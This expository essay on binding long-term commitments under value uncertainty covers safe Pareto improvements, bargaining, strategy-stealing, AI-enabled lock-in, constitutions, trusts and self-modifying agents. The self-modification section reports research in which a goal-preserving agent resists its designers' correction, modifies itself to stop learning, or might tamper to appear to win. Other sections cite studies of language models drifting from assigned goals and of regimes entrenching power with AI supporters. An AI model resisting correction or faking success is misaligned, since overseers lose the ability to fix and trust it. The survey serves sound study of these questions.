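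For the guarantee to hold, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the stewards never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in labels and units. The second assumption could fail if the stewards become bolder because they know that an unarmed clash is harmless. If the neighbour's steward would have backed down from an armed demand but now makes a demand too, the founder gets 1 instead of 2. Each side must also be able to read the other's deed and rely on it, since a founder who secretly armed would gain 5.

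The neighbour still gets 0 wherever she would have backed down. DiGiovanni counts this as an advantage, because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and neither gives up bargaining power. DiGiovanni also warns that a party can rule out such an improvement by making an incompatible commitment too early. So if the founder must sign a demand in a hurry, he should at least word it to give way to the unarmed version if the neighbour's deed contains a matching clause.

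The parties can get a similar result without altering the stewards' incentives. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let computer programs act for the players. The programs compute the default outcome and, if it is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, move to one that is at least as good for both players.

Not every conflict has a safe Pareto improvement. The meadow has one because the unarmed options existed and neither steward would have used them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a version of Chicken that has none, even if the players can pay each other. The payoffs add up to 6 unless both drivers dare, in which case each gets −9. The players can still gain by bringing in an outsider. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they agree beforehand that if both write "dare", they won't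 crash but will pay the outsider 24 between them, which leaves each with −9 as before. An outsider who thinks each will write "dare" one time in six should pay up to 24 ÷ 36, or two thirds of a point, for this promise, and the players keep the fee whatever they write.

The researchers also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of actions per player from three to nine. Allowing payments between the players made these improvements much more common, but also tended to make them harder to agree on, because a game often has several and the players prefer different ones.

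### Finding shared gains

The arborist and the baker can also resolve their conflict by each taking the part of the orange they value more. If the arborist values only the seeds and the baker only the rind, this division is worth twice as much to each of them as half the orange. If the arborist instead gave the seeds 80% of the weight and the rind 20%, and the baker did the reverse, it would be worth 0.8 to each, compared with 0.5 for half the orange. If both had the same weights, separating the seeds from the rind could not make both better off than an even split.

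London and Mohseni prove that, in a symmetric Nash bargain, refining what the parties are bargaining over raises the expected payoff of both, as long as there is some chance that their weights differ. The gain is largest when the weights are opposed. Their proof relies on the claim that neither party can lose when more agreements become possible, which isn't true of the Nash solution in general. For example, if the only plan available were the one that gave the founder and the neighbour 60 each, adding the plan worth 50 to him and 100 to her would lower his payoff from 60 to 50.

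The conclusion still holds if the two parts of the orange are equally valuable and neither party knows in advance who will have which weights. When the weights differ, the Nash product rises. The average of two payoffs is never below the square root of their product, so the average rises too. Since both parties have the same prospects beforehand, each can expect to gain. After the discovery, one may still have gained much less than the other.

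A second theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to zero. Suppose the founder has an act that gives him 1 and takes 1 from the neighbour. He notices that he could do it in spring, for payoffs of 3 and 0, or in autumn, for payoffs of −1 and −2. The payoffs still average 1 and −1, but both sides prefer spring, when the total is 3. London and Mohseni prove that when one player splits an act in this way, the expected total in the best equilibrium rises above zero. The reason is that the players can drop a version if they both prefer the other, and when they disagree, the total is on average no worse than before.

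This theorem guarantees less than the bargaining theorem. It concerns the players' total, so one player might lose. It also assumes that the players have the same beliefs and reach the equilibrium with the highest total. The proof requires that good news for one player doesn't tend to be bad news for the other. London and Mohseni note that the result doesn't apply to games like chess, where both players know that refinement can't create a shared gain.

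An agent that can't refine its values gives up these gains and may deprive others of them. If the arborist had signed a permanent claim to half of every orange, both would have stayed at 0.5. The founder can reduce the loss by letting his trustees trade, so that a neighbour who can still refine her values can propose a better division. But the trustees can accept only changes that count as improvements under the deed. If the deed measures comfort by the number of homes, they will see no difference between water in spring and water in autumn.

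### Keeping influence while values are unsettled

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano considers whether people could keep their share of influence over the future before they know what they want to do with it. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with fixed aims could use to gain influence, people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much. They would gain *flexible* influence, such as money, knowledge or strategic positions, which they could later use for whatever they decided on.

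Suppose such an AI system controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI system, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect equal shares, which would leave people with 99%.

*Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, by Jessica Taylor, covers games in which the players' shares always add up to 1 and the rules treat all players alike. A coalition with half the players can copy the policies of the other half and expect half the total. A coalition with two thirds can split into two groups that each copy the remaining third, and expect two thirds. With 60% of the players, a coalition can be sure of an expected share of only half by this method. The coalition also has to know the other players' policies to copy them.

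Smaller coalitions have no such assurance. In a game like Taylor's example, 100 players each pick one of 100 colours, and those who picked the most popular colour share a prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random colour, each of the other 49 has a 1% chance of matching it, and together the 49 can expect less than 1% of the prize. So a founder with a minority of the resources can't count on keeping his share, however well he copies.

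Christiano also lists ways the assumption can fail even for a majority. Several arise because some aims are easier to pursue than others. An AI system or an institution is easier to build for a goal that is easy to check, such as the number of homes, than for whatever people would want after reflection. Simple goals are easier to unite around. People who intend to decide later must stay alive and keep their judgement, so a rival can gain by attacking or manipulating them, while an agent with a fixed goal may not need anyone to survive. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits. People also care about things besides long-run influence and will use some of their resources on them. Finally, the total isn't fixed, so a party that minds destruction less can extract concessions by threatening it.

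Copying can also destroy what the copier might turn out to value. If the neighbour grows rich by damming every stream, the founder can keep pace by damming his own streams, but he then loses most of what matters under V3.

The assumption is most useful to an agent that will eventually find out what it values, because it gives the agent a reason to think it can wait without falling behind. The founder has good reason to gather flexible influence if he can hand his resources to an assembly that can reflect. But if the deed fixes his values permanently, any influence he keeps will serve whatever values he wrote down.

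## Keeping a fixed policy in force

All the guarantees so far assume that someone carries out the deed. Policy C, the joint design, scores at least 40 by every value only if the trustees build it and keep it going. If they abandon it halfway through the settlement's life, and what replaces it is worthless by V3, C's V3 score falls to about 20, assuming value builds up evenly over time.

Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. For the deed to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of failure could be no more than about one in ten million.

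### How fixed instructions fail

A clerk who recopies the deed may leave out the word "not", and later clerks will copy the mistake. To guard against this, the founder can keep three copies in different places and have the trustees compare them every year and replace any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being damaged in a year, the chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%.

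Good copies of the deed don't help if the trustees stop wanting to follow it. They will die, and their successors may have other aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most regimes must change hands for other reasons. Some fall to outside force, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years, when Germany lost the war.

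Even loyal trustees with a perfect copy of the deed may not know what to do. Suppose the deed requires a stove in every home, and two centuries later the valley is so hot that people need shade instead. The trustees could install stoves, as the deed says, or plant trees to serve what they take to be its purpose, and they can't ask the founder what he meant. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about the Bible, which still influences people but doesn't contain enough detail to show what its writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise.

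### Whether technology could hold values in place

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove most of these causes of failure. An institution could store its goals in a mind instead of a text. The mind might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders. Later generations could ask it about cases nobody had foreseen.

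Storing such a mind accurately looks feasible. A calculation in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* starts from the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 errors a day in every hundred billion bits. If a computer keeps three copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value every day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about a million errors in a billion years. With five copies of each bit, the data would have a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without an error. Five backup sites would protect against fires and earthquakes even if each site had a one in a thousand chance of destruction every day, provided that someone always replaced a lost site within a day. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

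Accurate storage doesn't stop an AI system's goals from changing as it learns, and a useful system has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose that the systems check one another. When a new problem comes up, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned the most. The founder would do something equivalent if he woke himself as he was on the day of signing, told that earlier self about the heat, and asked whether he still wanted stoves.

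They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that such an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. These claims assume that someone can make AI systems pursue the intended goals, and that the institution has no serious military or economic rivals.

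Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that arrangements of this kind are fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes. MacAskill thinks the past is a poor guide to how long the effects of today's choices will last. Such effects have usually washed out over long periods, and many people expect that to continue, but death, new inventions and foreign rivals caused much of the past upheaval, and all three could stop doing so. A long period of unpredictable change can still end in a lasting state, as a roulette ball eventually settles into a slot. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

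A regime wouldn't need a permanent method of keeping power at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. This works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the regime would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved at every stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, this halving would require the risk per year to fall by three quarters each time.

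MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime can't easily ensure its human supporters will always be loyal, but could do so much more easily with AI supporters. A world government with such supporters and no rivals might keep its first constitution for an extremely long time.

### Objections to permanent lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a long life brings stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also expects any power that ruled Earth's civilisation to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last for ever.

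The comparison with firms is weaker than it looks, because no firm can bring back its founders in their original state to inspect the accounts. Software is a better comparison, since old programs often fail because everything around them has changed, even when every bit is intact. A restored mind would likewise know nothing about the world it had to judge and would depend on whoever briefed it.

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* raises a more serious difficulty. A civilisation might fix the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems might then find an argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the systems share the flaw in reasoning that makes it convincing. A majority vote would fail to catch the mistake because the systems' errors aren't independent, and everyone would sincerely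 pursue the original goal while producing something else.

One reply in the discussion is that a careful civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and systems review it. Another is that an institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including most philosophy. The reader answers that feasibility matters less than how much would be lost. If the only way to fix a value destroys 99% of what could be achieved in terms of that value, few people should want to use it.

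The discussion also concedes that rivalry between several powers could prevent lock-in, unless they agreed on a shared institution or each became secure against attack. The founder governs one valley and has a neighbour upstream, so he is far from the uncontested dominance the argument requires. If he did have that power, it would keep a mistaken deed in force as firmly as a correct one. If policy A were in force and V3 were right, the settlement would score 0 for as long as the system worked.

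### When an agent preserves its own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can rewrite itself. Each action both does something in the world and chooses the policy or goal the agent will have at the next step. Whether the agent keeps its current policy or goal depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
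|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present or its new policy | Adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its new policy | Keeps serving its present goal |

In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a command that changes its goal. A hedonistic agent uses the command to give itself the highest score whatever happens on the board. An ignorant agent might use it by accident, because it assumes it will keep playing as before. A realistic agent recognizes that it would play worse after the change, which is bad by its current goal, so it doesn't use the command.

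The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is acting optimally now and considers a new policy that would act worse than its present one after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, adopting the new policy would have a lower expected score than taking the same action in the world and keeping the present policy. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it. The next policy must also act optimally, so the same argument applies to the step after that.

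The founder wants this assurance from his trustees, but it protects whatever goal they start with. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If they meant its goal to change as it learned more about their values, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the board so that it appears to have won.

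### When small errors grow

The theorem requires an agent that always chooses the best option available. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens if the agent's expected total reward can fall short of the best possible by up to ε. As in the earlier result about correctable mistakes, each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before.

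A loss of δ that begins at step *t* counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent may accept a loss that looks no larger than ε from there, so δ can be as large as ε ÷ γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially until the agent has nothing left to lose. With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can collect from any point onwards is 100. If ε is 1, the limits are:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards, out of 100 |
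|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2.7 |
| 201 | 7.5 |
| 301 | 20 |
| 401 | 56 |
| 460 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues prove that this can nearly happen, but don't claim that it will happen to every such agent. Trustees who care a little less about each later year could appoint successors who will ruin the valley in five centuries, and at the time it would look like a tiny oversight. The danger grows faster if the trustees discount the future more heavily.

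Three other imperfections, a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs and too much impatience, don't get worse in this way. If an agent with any of them chooses perfectly by its own standards, it has no reason to adopt a policy that serves its present goal less well, and its loss stays within a fixed limit. For example, if the value its goal assigns to each step is off by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 2 points out of 100 when γ is 0.99.

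A fixed limit on the loss can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.001 at each step, it could lose up to about 18 points out of 100. If they are wrong by up to 0.01, it could lose nearly everything. The founder should therefore worry about trustees who consistently misunderstand how the valley works as well as those who choose carelessly.

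All these results assume that the agent can change itself at will and that nobody corrects it from outside. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes the results on goal preservation as conditional and about idealised agents. It leaves open how well language models' goals survive long sequences of revisions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted, several drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many models put new money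 into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. A founder's successors could likewise follow the deed in every new decision but leave their predecessors' mistakes in place.

In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own standing instructions in 54 separate runs. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among their stated values, even in a run with more than 100 revisions. But Stroganov measured the wording of the instructions, not the models' behaviour. In Menon and colleagues' tests, models often recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it, so a policy's wording could survive long after the agent had stopped following it.

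### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are the closest thing to the founder's deed that people have tried in large numbers. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, studied those written since 1789 and found that half last no longer than about 19 years and only about one in five reaches 50. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a median of 19 years would mean a risk of about 3.6% a year, and only about one constitution in 1,500 would last two centuries. The risk varies widely between countries, and the constitutions of the United States (in force since 1789) and Norway (1814) have both lasted longer than that.

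Both countries have amended their constitutions many times. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are fairly easy to amend, detailed, and drafted with the participation of many groups. This is a correlation, and stable countries may be more willing to write flexible constitutions. But flexibility could plausibly help a constitution last, since people who can't change a rule they hate have more reason to throw out the whole document. Forbidding all amendments could therefore shorten the life of the founder's deed.

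Some drafters make only a few clauses permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, protects human dignity and the division of the country into states from amendment. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, Roznai (2017) found such clauses in 212 of 742 constitutions, including 17% of those enacted before 1945 and 54% of those enacted between 1989 and 2013.

A permanent clause stays in force only if the people who interpret it keep applying it. The 1982 constitution of Honduras barred presidents from serving a second term and forbade anyone to amend that rule. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, though nobody had amended it, and the sitting president won re-election in 2017.

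Drafters can also choose the wrong policy to protect, and a provision that keeps it in force then preserves the mistake. In March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently prevented Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery less than five years later.

### Trusts and narrow repair rules

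Charitable trusts resemble the deed in another way, because one person writes the instructions and many have no end date. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. He expected each fund to grow to about £4 million in 200 years. But apprenticeships declined, suitable borrowers became hard to find, and the managers turned to other investments. After 200 years, Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million, far less than Franklin had hoped.

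When a charitable purpose fails, courts in many countries can redirect the money under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Francis Jackson of Boston left money in trust to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, his relatives argued that the trusts had no purpose left. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court directed the money towards educating and supporting freed slaves and helping poor Black people in Boston.

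Courts don't use the doctrine merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for charity in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States. A takeover then raised their value to over $250 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, but in 1986 a court refused, because the foundation could still spend it in Marin. A wider rule might have helped more people, but it would also have given trustees who preferred another cause a reason to ask a court to change the terms of a gift.

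The founder could write a similar rule for his settlement. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some change in the valley will make C impossible, so that it scores 0 under every value. C's average then falls from 61 to 42.7. If a repair clause would let the trustees recover 80% of C's original score in that case, the average rises to about 57.3. But the clause might also let the trustees take over the deed and impose D, which averages 10. The clause is worth including if the chance of that is below about 31%.

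He can reduce that chance by limiting what counts as failure, letting someone other than the trustees decide whether it has happened, and allowing changes only to the clause that failed. He should also write down the purpose of each clause. Suppose the deed reserves a meadow for V3, and a flood washes it away. If the deed states only "keep this meadow wild", the trustees may decide that the purpose has become impossible and build on what is left. If it states that the meadow is there to preserve untouched land, the nearest substitute is another wild part of the valley. But a very broad purpose, such as "the good of the settlement", would allow almost any change.

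Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Cy-près is much narrower. It helped Jackson's trustees because the world had changed while his basic aim still made sense. It wouldn't help a founder who signed A when V3 was right, because building the town would still be possible.
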